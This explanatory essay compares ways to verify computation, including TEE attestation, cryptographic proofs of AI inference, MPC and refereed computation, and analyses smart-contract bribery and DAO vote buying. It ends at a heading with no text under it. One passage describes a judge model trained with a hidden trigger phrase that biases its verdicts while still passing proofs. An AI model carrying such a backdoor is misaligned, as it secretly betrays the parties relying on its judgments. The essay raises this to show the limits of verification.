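A reader of the essay asked whether its advice meant giving up on TEEs and trusting Google, Amazon or Microsoft. In the lunch deal, trusting one of these companies is at least easier than trusting the caterer. The cloud company only has to leave the machine alone. It doesn't have to judge the deal or know what the program does, and it has little reason to risk its reputation over a staff list.

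In practice, the firm would have to trust more than the company's guards. The essay warns that a Google virtual machine receives configuration tables from its host that can contain executable code. Google publishes no signed reference values for those tables, so the firm can't easily check them. The essay concludes that Google could use them to put a backdoor into a supposedly protected machine, although it offers no evidence that Google has done so.

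### Governments and the manufacturers' keys

A government may be able to force cloud companies and chip makers to do things they would not do voluntarily. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to national security letters, US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay argues that a government could force cloud companies to capture data entering or leaving the TEE, and chip makers to hand over keys.

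The essay probably expects too much of these letters. A demand for records does not obviously cover altering a running machine, which would need a different legal power. But other kinds of compulsion are possible, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list government or police orders among the ways someone could get access to install their device.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, sees TEEs partly as a defence against such orders. In remarks the essay quotes, she argues that they are meant to make compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive. She adds that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company that stole from its customers. This is a good reason to trust a large company in a country with independent courts and a free press, but a weaker one elsewhere.

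Manufacturers certify their chips' secret keys. AMD's certificate service, for example, supplies a certificate for a given chip and firmware version. It is less certain whether manufacturers also keep copies of the keys. The essay considers it almost certain that Intel and AMD retain the underlying secrets, but calls this speculative and cites no direct evidence.

AMD's certificates offer some indirect evidence that the company keeps a secret from which it can compute each chip's keys. Shen and Qin describe three layers of updatable firmware, each with 256 possible version numbers, giving about 16.8 million combinations per chip. AMD has to certify keys for firmware that it writes long after selling the chip. It could have stored millions of public keys for each chip in advance, but keeping a secret from which to compute them would be simpler. This is an inference from the design, and AMD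 may use another method.

A manufacturer could forge the attestation behind a promise even if it had kept no copies of its chips' secrets. It could certify a new key that no chip contains and sign the false attestation with that key. Retained secrets would be more useful against a verifier that accepts only chips on an approved list, because the manufacturer could use them to impersonate a listed chip.

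### Ways to vouch for the machine

The most direct remedy is for the operator to sign a statement about custody. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator confirm that it controls a machine with a particular identifier, and the firm's agent compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. If a thief extracts a key, the operator can reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. Hosting companies of any size could offer this.

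The system was not ready for normal use when the essay appeared. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. The firm would also need a list of operators it trusts, because otherwise a caterer with its own server could endorse itself.

Amazon and Microsoft already sign attestations for machines in their clouds. Amazon's Nitro has a simple attestation, but unlike Intel's and AMD's TEEs, it doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. On Azure, the chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and outsiders can't confirm that this layer matches the source code Microsoft publishes.

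*Proof of Cloud* proposes pairing the TEE's attestation with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate component that records how a server started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the design checks that both attestations come from the same machine. A forger with a server at home would therefore lack the TPM attestation. The researchers built a version for Intel TDX on Google's machines, but AMD's chips don't yet provide all the measurements it needs.

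This design assumes that the data centre is a neutral third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from an attack. As with the formula for colluding providers, that assumption is safe only if what is being protected is worth less than a certain amount. It clearly holds for a staff list, but may not for a wallet containing billions of dollars.

An alliance also called Proof of Cloud takes a more basic approach, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular chip, so the firm doesn't need the provider's signature. But the firm has to trust the witnesses, and the provider's security after they leave. Visiting machines one by one is also slow, and smart contracts could not check the alliance's registry when the essay appeared.

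The firm could also require attestations from several manufacturers, for example by accepting a decision only if the same program reached it on an Intel machine and an AMD machine. A forger would then need to break both. However, the two systems share some weaknesses, and TEE.fail extracted keys from both. The Nvidia example also shows that a second attestation adds little if nobody checks that it belongs to the right machine.

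Open hardware would remove the need to rely on Intel or AMD. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to publish chip designs and let outsiders inspect finished chips without destroying them. Its proposed signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny variations in its own silicon instead of storing it. An attacker who probed those variations would probably destroy them. The firm would still have to trust the design, the factory and the inspectors, and the signing chip alone is a four-year research programme.

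### More operators help integrity and hurt secrecy

The firm could also have several operators run the same program and compare the results. If one of them is honest, it will report a different answer when the others cheat. But if the program needs the staff list, every operator receives a copy, and any of them could leak it.

Suppose each of n operators has an independent probability p of being corrupt. A false result goes unnoticed only if all of them are corrupt and agree on the same lie, which has a probability of at most pⁿ. The list is at risk if even one is corrupt, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, the figures are:

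| Operators | All are corrupt | At least one is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

Adding operators therefore makes sense for a program that picks the cheapest caterer from public offers, but not for one that handles a confidential staff list. The integrity figures also overstate the benefit, because one flaw in a chip that all the operators use could corrupt them all at once. Spreading the operators across countries makes it harder for one government to control every result, but gives more governments access to the secret.

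Multiparty computation can reduce this conflict by splitting the list among the operators so that none of them sees all of it. If it took any three of five operators to reconstruct the list, the chance that enough of them are corrupt would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single operator. However, the operators have to exchange many more messages, which slows the program, especially when they are far apart.

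## Checking AI computation with cryptography instead of trusted hardware

A caterer that extracts the key from one chip can forge an attestation for any program. It can't do the same with a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, because nobody needs a secret key inside a chip to vouch for the proof. Suppose the lunch escrow pays out on the verdict of a language model that some company runs on its own servers. A proof of inference would show that the agreed model, given the agreed evidence, produced this verdict. (Inference means running a trained model.)

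The company makes such a proof in four steps. First, it publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that stops the company from changing them later. It then rewrites the model as arithmetic in a finite field, which here means whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Next, it runs this version on the evidence and records the intermediate values. Finally, it proves that those values satisfy every equation in the rewritten model.

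### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Freivalds' check, which the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, catches a wrong product without redoing the multiplication. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

and suppose somebody claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by B and then by A:

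B × (1, 2) = (17, 23), and A × (17, 23) = (63, 143).

Multiplying the same vector by C also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If C had 51 in place of 50, the result would be (63, 145) and the claim would fail.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The check multiplies a vector by a matrix three times, which takes 3n². For n = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

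The verifier must choose the vector after the other side has fixed its claim. Someone who knew the vector would be (1, 2) could claim [[19, 22], [45, 49]], which is wrong but also gives (63, 143). If the verifier draws each entry of the vector at random from a field of p elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. This is because a wrong C has at least one wrong entry, and whatever the vector's other entries are, only one value of the entry that multiplies it lets that row pass.

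A smart contract can't exchange messages back and forth with the prover, so the prover has to generate the random numbers itself without being able to choose them. It computes them from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. A cheating prover could keep changing its false claim slightly until the hash produced numbers that let the claim pass, so the chance of this on each try has to be tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai that calculates with a prime of about 2.1 billion but draws its random numbers from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

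A client that can take part in the computation has a cheaper option. In *Maverick* (2026), the client hands the matrix work to a server and checks each answer. A laptop could use the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second. (A token is a word or part of one.)

### From one product to a whole model

The verifier needs the matrices to run Freivalds' check, but for a large model they fill hundreds of gigabytes and may be secret. The sum-check protocol reduces what the verifier needs to a single value. Suppose a prover claims that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, at positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the number at each position and can also be evaluated at other values of x and y.

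1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 23.
2. The prover sends f(5, y), which is 11 + y. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23 as they should. The verifier picks y = 3 and gets 14.
3. The verifier checks that f(5, 3) really is 14.

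A prover that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The prover then has to defend that value in the next step, and at the end it has to defend a false value of f itself. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 steps.

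Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so the same procedure works for matrices, with curves in place of lines. Sable starts at the model's output and applies the procedure backwards, layer by layer. Each step reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input and its weights, until Sable reaches the prompt.

The verifier still needs the equivalent of f(5, 3) for the weights. A polynomial commitment lets the prover supply this one value with evidence that it fits the committed weights. Sable first expands the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes at least half of the coded values, and publishes a hash covering all the coded values. The verifier then makes 153 random queries into the coded values.

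### Softmax, rounding and numbers that wrap around

Some steps in a language model require more than addition and multiplication. Softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, uses exponentials and division. Normalisation, which keeps the values in a layer at a steady size, uses a square root. Provers usually handle such steps with a table of precomputed answers, and prove that every answer they used is in the table. Sable's table has 67 million rows, and the proof for a 16,384-token text requires about 720 billion lookups.

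Finite-field arithmetic can let a wrong answer pass. With a prime of 7, 3 × 5 wraps around to 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. A prover could therefore report 1 where the model should have calculated 15, and the equation would still hold. Sums inside a language model can reach a billion, close enough to Sable's prime to make this a risk, so Solberg adds limits to every equation and proves that nothing within those limits can wrap around.

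Rounding causes more trouble in practice. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which the GPU rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the GPU and on what else it is processing. Most proof systems avoid this by replacing the model with an integer version that always rounds the same way, but this version is a slightly different model. On a standard text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

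This difference is awkward for a company that already serves the original model to millions of people, because the proof would be about a model the company doesn't serve. It hardly matters for the lunch escrow, because the two agents can name the integer version in their contract and lose only a little accuracy.

### The largest models with proofs by late 2026

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to produce a zero-knowledge proof of one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still reported that such proofs took thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference and called them infeasible for large models.

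That changed in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had done this, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second.

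The table compares FlashProve with two of Solberg's tests. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable, short text | Sable, long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Work | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
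| Proving time on one GPU | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds | 397.5 seconds |
| Main memory | 260–290 GB | 108 GB | 188 GB |
| Proof size | 19 MB per request | 141 MB | 362 MB |
| Verification | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core | 40 seconds on one core |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 72–94 times | 50 times | 41 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | No |

Sable's ratios look better partly because Solberg measured them against his own integer engine. Against a faster standard engine, the ratio for the short text is about 90. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but a company does this only once for about 16 million requests.

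At rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. That is negligible for an $800 lunch order, but it could double the cost of a typical x402 payment.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. That could be enough for a judge that answers "firm" or "caterer", but not for one that has to give reasons. A Sable proof covers the whole reply. If the model picks its words partly at random, Sable also fixes the random numbers using a value from the client, so the company can't rerun the judge until it likes the verdict.

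Of the two, only FlashProve suits a secret model. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. FlashProve comes with a Lean proof that its protocol hides the weights and rejects false claims. Pogorelec notes, however, that nobody has formally checked the proving program and that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A bug in the proving program couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might leak the weights.

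Inference with proofs may keep getting faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable reached 53 tokens per second on one H100 with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. By mid-August the company hadn't said which proof system it used, so outsiders couldn't tell what its proofs guarantee.

None of these proofs is practical to check on a blockchain yet, because every node would have to store at least 19 MB and spend many seconds checking it. A recursive proof, a short proof that somebody has correctly verified a long one, would solve this, but Solberg has so far built only the first component. Until recursive proofs are ready, somebody has to check the proof off-chain and report the result to the escrow. Anyone who suspects a false report can repeat the check.

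### Checking only a sample

A proof takes much less work to produce if it covers only part of the computation. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), lets the company keep running its normal floating-point model, records the model's intermediate values and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. The company learns which pieces it has to prove only after committing to all the values.

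Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If the company did half of the work wrongly, each sample would have an even chance of missing the bad half, so the probability that all 105 samples from a pool miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the company would have less than one chance in two trillion of passing. Catching a company that did only a tenth of the work wrongly, with the same reliability, takes 691 samples per pool.

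This is a sensible way to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, since nearly all of its work would then be wrong, but a bad way to check a judge. At Song's default settings, a company can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, and changing one token is enough to switch a verdict from "firm" to "caterer". Song excludes such small changes from what the system protects against.

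The approach is also less mature. Song's main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, although verification took about ten milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter scheme that reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to a whole run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM.

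### Proofs of training

Some promises are about how a model was trained. The caterer might promise, for example, not to train its model on the firm's staff list. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes *ZkAudit*, which checks such promises in two stages. First, the developer commits to the training data and the finished weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Later, an auditor can ask for a proof of some fact about the data or the weights, such as that none of the firm's phone numbers appear in the data.

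Training is much harder to prove than inference because it is a very long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 would take almost 290 years to prove that a model had processed a trillion tokens, not counting the weight updates. Developers train large models on many trillions. Ten thousand H100s would cut the time to about 11 days per trillion tokens, which is conceivable for a government auditing one important model but wildly impractical for a small business such as a caterer.

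Published work is still far from this. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a single sequence of 512 tokens, and it adds up the times of separate operations instead of timing a complete proof. Its method proves the value of a training objective for committed weights, which is much less than proving the training run that produced those weights.

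### Computing on data that nobody sees

A proof of inference can hide the model from the verifier, but the company that runs the model still sees the prompt. Even if the caterer proved that it had used the staff list only to count meals, it could still have copied the list first. Multiparty computation avoids this because no single computer holds the list.

The simplest form uses additive secret sharing. Suppose two firms need 40 and 25 lunches and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. They use two servers and calculate modulo 1,000, so 1,040 counts as 40. Each firm sends server 1 a random number and sends server 2 the number that must be added to it to get the firm's true figure.

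| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's shares | 713 | 327 | 40 |
| Second firm's shares | 302 | 723 | 25 |
| Sum | 15 | 50 | 65 |

Each server sees only numbers that look random, yet the servers' two sums add up to 65. If the servers collude, they can add 713 and 327 and learn that the first firm ordered 40 lunches. With more servers, the secret is safe as long as one of them refuses to collude.

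Additions are fast because each server works alone. To multiply two secret numbers, the servers have to exchange messages, and to compare two numbers they need many more. Language models need a lot of both operations. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) shows how much communication even a small model can need. The model predicts whether a drug acts on a protein. With the drug, the protein and the model all secret, one prediction takes about 435,000 comparisons. With a standard method, each server sends 481 MB in 1,727 rounds of messages. If a round between distant servers takes 50 milliseconds, the waiting alone lasts 86 seconds. Using a better comparison method, redesigning the model and keeping only the drug secret reduced these figures to 37 rounds and half a megabyte.

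Language models still run very slowly under cryptography. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, so a 100-word verdict would take more than eight hours. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects 18 to 58 GB of messages per token and a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

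Many of the faster systems also assume that the servers follow the protocol. *FuseFSS* (2026), which runs language models on two servers with one GPU each, makes this "semi-honest" assumption. In the lunch example, server 1 could report 115 instead of 15, and the firms would order 165 lunches without noticing the error. Protocols that catch this exist, but they are slower. MPC is practical for checking whether two agents' price limits overlap, which takes only one comparison, but not yet for letting a large model negotiate in secret.

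### Letting a judge recompute one step

Refereed computation takes the least computation of the alternatives because nobody proves anything unless there is a dispute. Suppose two servers run the same program of about a million steps and report different results. A judge asks each server for a hash of the program's entire memory at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the servers first diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they first diverged in the first half. The judge keeps halving the disputed section and, after about 20 questions, finds one step where the servers agree on the input but not on the output. It then recomputes that step to determine which server is wrong.

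The result is correct as long as at least one of the servers is honest. *Verde* (2025) adapts the method to AI, including training. The judge first finds the disputed training or inference step, then the single disputed operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication.

This requires honest servers to get identical results, which different GPUs often don't. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers at a time in different orders, so a judge could punish an honest server because its chip produced a different result.

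Verde uses RepOps, a library that produces identical bits on different GPUs and covers all the operations in the Llama family of models. RepOps slows the computation, but the total computation, including the second server's, stays below ten times that of an ordinary run. The other option is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate values, which can reveal a changed model without an exact match, although any tolerance also leaves some room for undetected cheating.

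In an optimistic version, a single server posts the result, as with an optimistic oracle. This costs little more than running the model once, but someone has to check the result. That is less of a worry with an AI judge, because an agent that loses an $800 verdict has a strong incentive to rerun the model, which costs a few cents at most.

A challenger needs the model's weights and the full prompt, which is a problem when either is secret. Song points out that this rules out companies that keep their models private, since no outsider could run a second copy.

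### Which method suits which promise

| Method | Cost relative to an ordinary run | Who can see the data | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | About 40 to 95 times | The company running the model | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| MPC | About 1,000 to 100,000 times for a large model | Nobody, unless all the servers collude | At least one server, and often that all of them follow the protocol |
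| Refereed computation | 2 to 10 times, or about once if nobody checks | Every server and any challenger | At least one honest server or challenger, and the judge |
| TEE | Usually less than 1.2 times | Nobody, unless somebody breaks the chip's protection | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine |

Refereed computation looks best for the lunch judge, because both agents have already seen the evidence and can choose a model with public weights. They need a proof of inference only if they want a company's secret model as their judge, and then the company has to produce the proof.

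The staff list is different because the promise is to keep it secret. A proof of inference doesn't help with that, and refereed computation makes secrecy harder to keep. MPC works only if a simple program can do the job, such as counting meals by type. If a language model has to read private data, a TEE is the only one of the four fast enough to use today, despite the forged attestations.

The methods also fail differently. A compromised TEE keeps producing attestations that look valid, and MPC servers can collude without leaving a trace. A proof of inference has no operator who could secretly break it, but a bug in the verifier could let false proofs through until somebody noticed.

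### What a perfect proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced a certain reply but, like an attestation, it doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. A company could train a judge to favour any caterer whose delivery report contains the phrase "fresh seasonal produce", commit to its weights and produce a valid proof of every biased verdict. The two agents could test the judge beforehand, but they would be unlikely to try that phrase. Constantin mentions one real improvement, that independent evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves.

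A proof also can't show that nobody ran another model as well. Constantin reports that regulators might use FlashProve to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. For that, they would also need to account for all of the chips' time, because a company could prove every reply it gives to customers and use its spare chips for something else. According to Song, the proof shows that a company has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did what.

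This matters if the caterer promises that only one approved model will ever read the staff list, but not for the escrow, which can ignore any verdict that comes without a proof.

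## Contracts that enforce bribes, vote buying and threats

A smart contract that can check a proof and pay for it will do so whatever the proof is about, because it checks only things like signatures, dates and hashes. It therefore enforces a bribe as reliably as an ordinary purchase. Courts also consider a contract's purpose. Leskelä points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages unless somebody pays.

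Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), by Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels, explains why vote markets usually fail in political elections. Buying votes is mostly a crime, a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote as they like, and the buyer may never pay. But many blockchain votes are public, so a smart contract can check how someone voted and pay them automatically, and pseudonyms make prosecution harder.

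### A bribe that costs the briber nothing

Some voting oracles, such as Kleros, pay voters who side with the majority. Suppose 101 people vote, and each earns $10 for being on the winning side and nothing otherwise. The true answer is A. A briber who wants B locks $550 in a smart contract that will pay $11 to everyone who voted B, but only if B loses. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

| | A wins | B wins |
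|---|---|---|
| **Votes A** | $10 | $0 |
| **Votes B** | $11, from the briber | $10 |

Voting B pays more whichever side wins, unless the other 100 votes split evenly, in which case either choice pays $10. If every voter sees this, B wins by 101 votes to none and the briber takes back the $550. The briber never needs to lock up more than $550, because B loses only if it gets 50 votes or fewer.

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes a bribery attack that he credits to Andrew Miller. P is the voter's normal reward and epsilon is the small extra the briber offers. Buterin notes that the attack works even if every voter is convinced it will fail, because the briber bears the cost of failure.

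Only the payment after a defeat needs a credible commitment, because by then the briber gains nothing by paying. A voter who is sure A will win gives up $10 by voting B, so the bribe is attractive only if the chance of receiving the $11 is above 10/11, or about 91%. Few people would trust an anonymous briber that much, but voters can trust money locked in a contract.

One response is a counter-bribe. Someone who wants the true answer can promise $11 to everyone who votes A if A loses. Losing voters now get $11 and winning voters get $10, so everyone wants to be in the minority. The vote should split about evenly, and one of the bribers will have to pay up to $550. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that simple majority votes may be somewhat resistant to the attack for this sort of reason. The attack is no longer free, but the oracle is not much use if its answer is close to random.

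An appeal to an honest court works better. If all 101 voters choose B and the court overturns the result, the briber owes them $1,111 under a contract based on the final outcome and gets nothing in return. The briber could tie the bribe to the first vote instead, but then voters who expect the appeal to succeed have no reason to choose B.

Without an honest court, a later round of voting could decide who deserved a reward in the earlier one. A briber would then have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin shows that this defence is fragile. If the briber actually pays everyone in one distant round, voters in the round before it will expect votes for B to be rewarded, and the same expectation carries back, round by round, to the present.

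Larger deposits make the attack more expensive to attempt. If voters on the losing side of a close vote forfeit $1,000 each, the bribe has to exceed $1,010, and the briber must lock more than $50,500. The briber still gets the money back if the attack succeeds, so larger deposits stop only attackers who can't raise that much. Honest voters also have to risk $1,000 each on questions that may have no clear answer.

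The voters could also cooperate against the briber. If 51 vote A and 50 vote B, the true answer wins and the voters collect the whole $550. Buterin considers a version in which each voter randomises, but finds that it fails because each does better by always choosing B. Assigning the votes in advance is only slightly more stable. A voter assigned to A neither gains nor loses by switching to B, but a single switch leaves the other 50 A voters with nothing. A second contract could hold them to the plan. If each of the 51 deposits more than $10 and forfeits it for voting B, A is their best choice whatever the others do. But they would have to organise this before the vote, and their votes would have to be public.

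A similar bribe works on voters who care about the result. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) describes a bribe that pays a large sum only to voters whose vote decides the outcome. Suppose A's victory is worth $100 to each of the 101 voters. The briber promises $101 to a B voter whose vote is decisive and $1 to any other B voter. Each voter is $1 better off choosing B in either case. If they all do, no single vote is decisive, so B wins and the briber pays $101 in total.

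### Bribing block producers, and paying for crimes

Block producers also earn money by siding with the majority. In 2015, a Bitcoin miner earned 25 bitcoin for a block on the version of the record that won and nothing for a block on a losing version. Buterin shows that a briber could promise to pay miners who work on a false version 25.01 bitcoin if that version loses. Bitcoin has survived despite this weakness, and Buterin suggests this may be because attackers can't be sure that enough miners are purely selfish.

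Patrick McCorry and co-authors later designed smart contracts for bribing miners. According to Hacking Distributed, such contracts can pay miners to leave out transactions, rewrite recent history or produce empty blocks. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) write that a signature or a zero-knowledge proof can often show that a block producer broke the rules as agreed with the briber, so the contract can exchange the bribe directly for the act.

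Spreading power among many small block producers can make bribery cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) explains that a small producer barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others. Suppose a successful attack would cost each of 1,000 producers $10,000, and each one that joins raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Joining raises a producer's own expected loss by $10, so a bribe of $11 is enough. The briber could bribe all of them for $11,000, while the attack would cost them $10 million in total.

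The lunch deal is too small to justify this attack. To keep the firm's objection out of Ethereum for the 24-hour challenge period, the caterer would have to influence about 7,200 blocks. Even at $1 a block, that would cost $7,200, nine times the $800 in escrow. A dispute over $1 million would be more tempting. On a network where one company orders the transactions, an attacker would have to bribe only that company.

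Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi studied contracts that pay for crimes, such as stealing a secret key or leaking confidential information. These contracts can appeal to criminals for the same reason escrow appeals to the firm and the caterer, which is that neither side has to trust the other to keep its word. They also share escrow's limits. A contract can verify a stolen key by checking it against the public key, but for most crimes in the physical world it needs an oracle whose operator is willing to report them.

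### Renting out votes in secret

The main targets for vote buying on blockchains are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their money in smart contracts and usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. An ordinary smart contract can buy those votes. Daian and his co-authors wrote one that collects voters' ether, votes "yes" with all of it, and then returns it with a share of the bribe. But anyone can see such a contract, count the votes it has bought and organise against it.

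A Dark DAO hides the vote purchase inside a TEE. The program in the TEE creates the voter's key, so the voter never sees it. The voter can still use the account to hold and spend money, but once they sell their vote on a proposal, the program signs only the buyer's choice on that proposal. Other people see only an ordinary account casting an ordinary vote. Nous Research's agent TEE_HEE held its wallet key in much the same way, though not for vote buying.

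Austgen and colleagues built the first working prototypes of the vote-buying scheme that Hacking Distributed had described five years earlier. The prototypes used Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose contracts run inside Intel TEEs, and targeted Snapshot, a voting website with more than 28,000 DAO pages. A vote seller's four transactions cost about a third of a US cent in total, excluding any payment from the buyer. Publishing the programs cost about two cents.

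The second prototype is easier to use but less secret. It splits a DAO's token into a new token that anyone can trade, which carries ownership and a share of the bribes, and the voting rights, which the program pools and auctions for each proposal. Members who never vote could make money by holding the new token, without dealing with a briber. However, whoever wins an auction can work out which accounts are taking part.

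In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) extended the method to other things that people are not supposed to sell, such as locked tokens and membership badges. With Flashbots' cooperation, they had a non-transferable staff badge issued to an account that a TEE program controlled. They could have upgraded the program to rent the badge out, but gave the key to a Flashbots employee instead. The wallet needed an average of 49 seconds between transactions if it accepted each new Ethereum block immediately, and over 17 minutes if it waited until the block was final.

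The same trick defeats voting rules meant to limit the power of the rich. Under quadratic voting, a member with 256 tokens in one account gets 16 votes, the square root of 256. If the member instead places four tokens in each of 64 accounts, most of them rented, each account gets two votes, for a total of 128. The program makes the account owners return the tokens.

All of this assumes the TEE is secure. A vote seller who extracted the key could take the bribe and then vote the other way, and someone who read the machine's memory could find out who had sold their votes. The forged attestations of 2025 and 2026 are therefore a problem for vote buyers too.

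In 2023, Austgen and colleagues didn't consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders controlled most DAOs and a briber could approach them directly. A Dark DAO becomes more useful when a briber has to reach thousands of small holders.

### What open vote markets show

Bribers may not need secrecy, because much of the vote buying in DAOs happens openly. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) call it legal. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) says only that it may well be legal, since the law increasingly allows it in proxy voting. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, report that one marketplace, Hidden Hand, has handled more than $35 million in bribes, mostly to influence which projects receive newly issued tokens.

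LobbyFi sells votes on more general questions. Holders of ARB, the token that governs the Arbitrum network, lend their votes to LobbyFi, which sells them as a block and passes income back to the holders. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 a buyer paid five ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB, tokens worth over $6.5 million. Somebody who rents votes this way does not bear the loss if the result damages Arbitrum and the tokens fall in value.

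The buyer supported a candidate for an oversight committee. According to *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, the votes moved him into the top five of twelve candidates, but he did not win one of the three seats.

In another election later in 2025, the security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ether to get onto Arbitrum's Security Council, the body that later froze ether stolen from Kelp DAO. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* presents this as a stress test and says the firm would have resigned the seat. Large voters who had held back their votes then used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it lost. Critics on the forum objected that even a brief change in the council's membership creates risk, and that blockful had caused the emergency it wanted funding to study.

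These cases show that votes can be bought cheaply, but that determined opponents can still defeat them. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to force through a harmful ordinary proposal, while vote markets and lenders together could supply about 75 million. They found no sign of a Dark DAO in Arbitrum, though a well-built one would leave few signs. Smaller DAOs with less active members are easier to capture.

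Vote buying can also help enforce a promise. In 2022, after a theft of $80 million, members of Tribe DAO voted to repay the victims and then reversed the decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They offered members roughly ten cents per token, over $9 million in total, to vote for repayment. In the final vote, members chose to repay. The two victims had a financial interest in the result, but they were also holding the DAO to its earlier decision.

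### Threats that everyone can read

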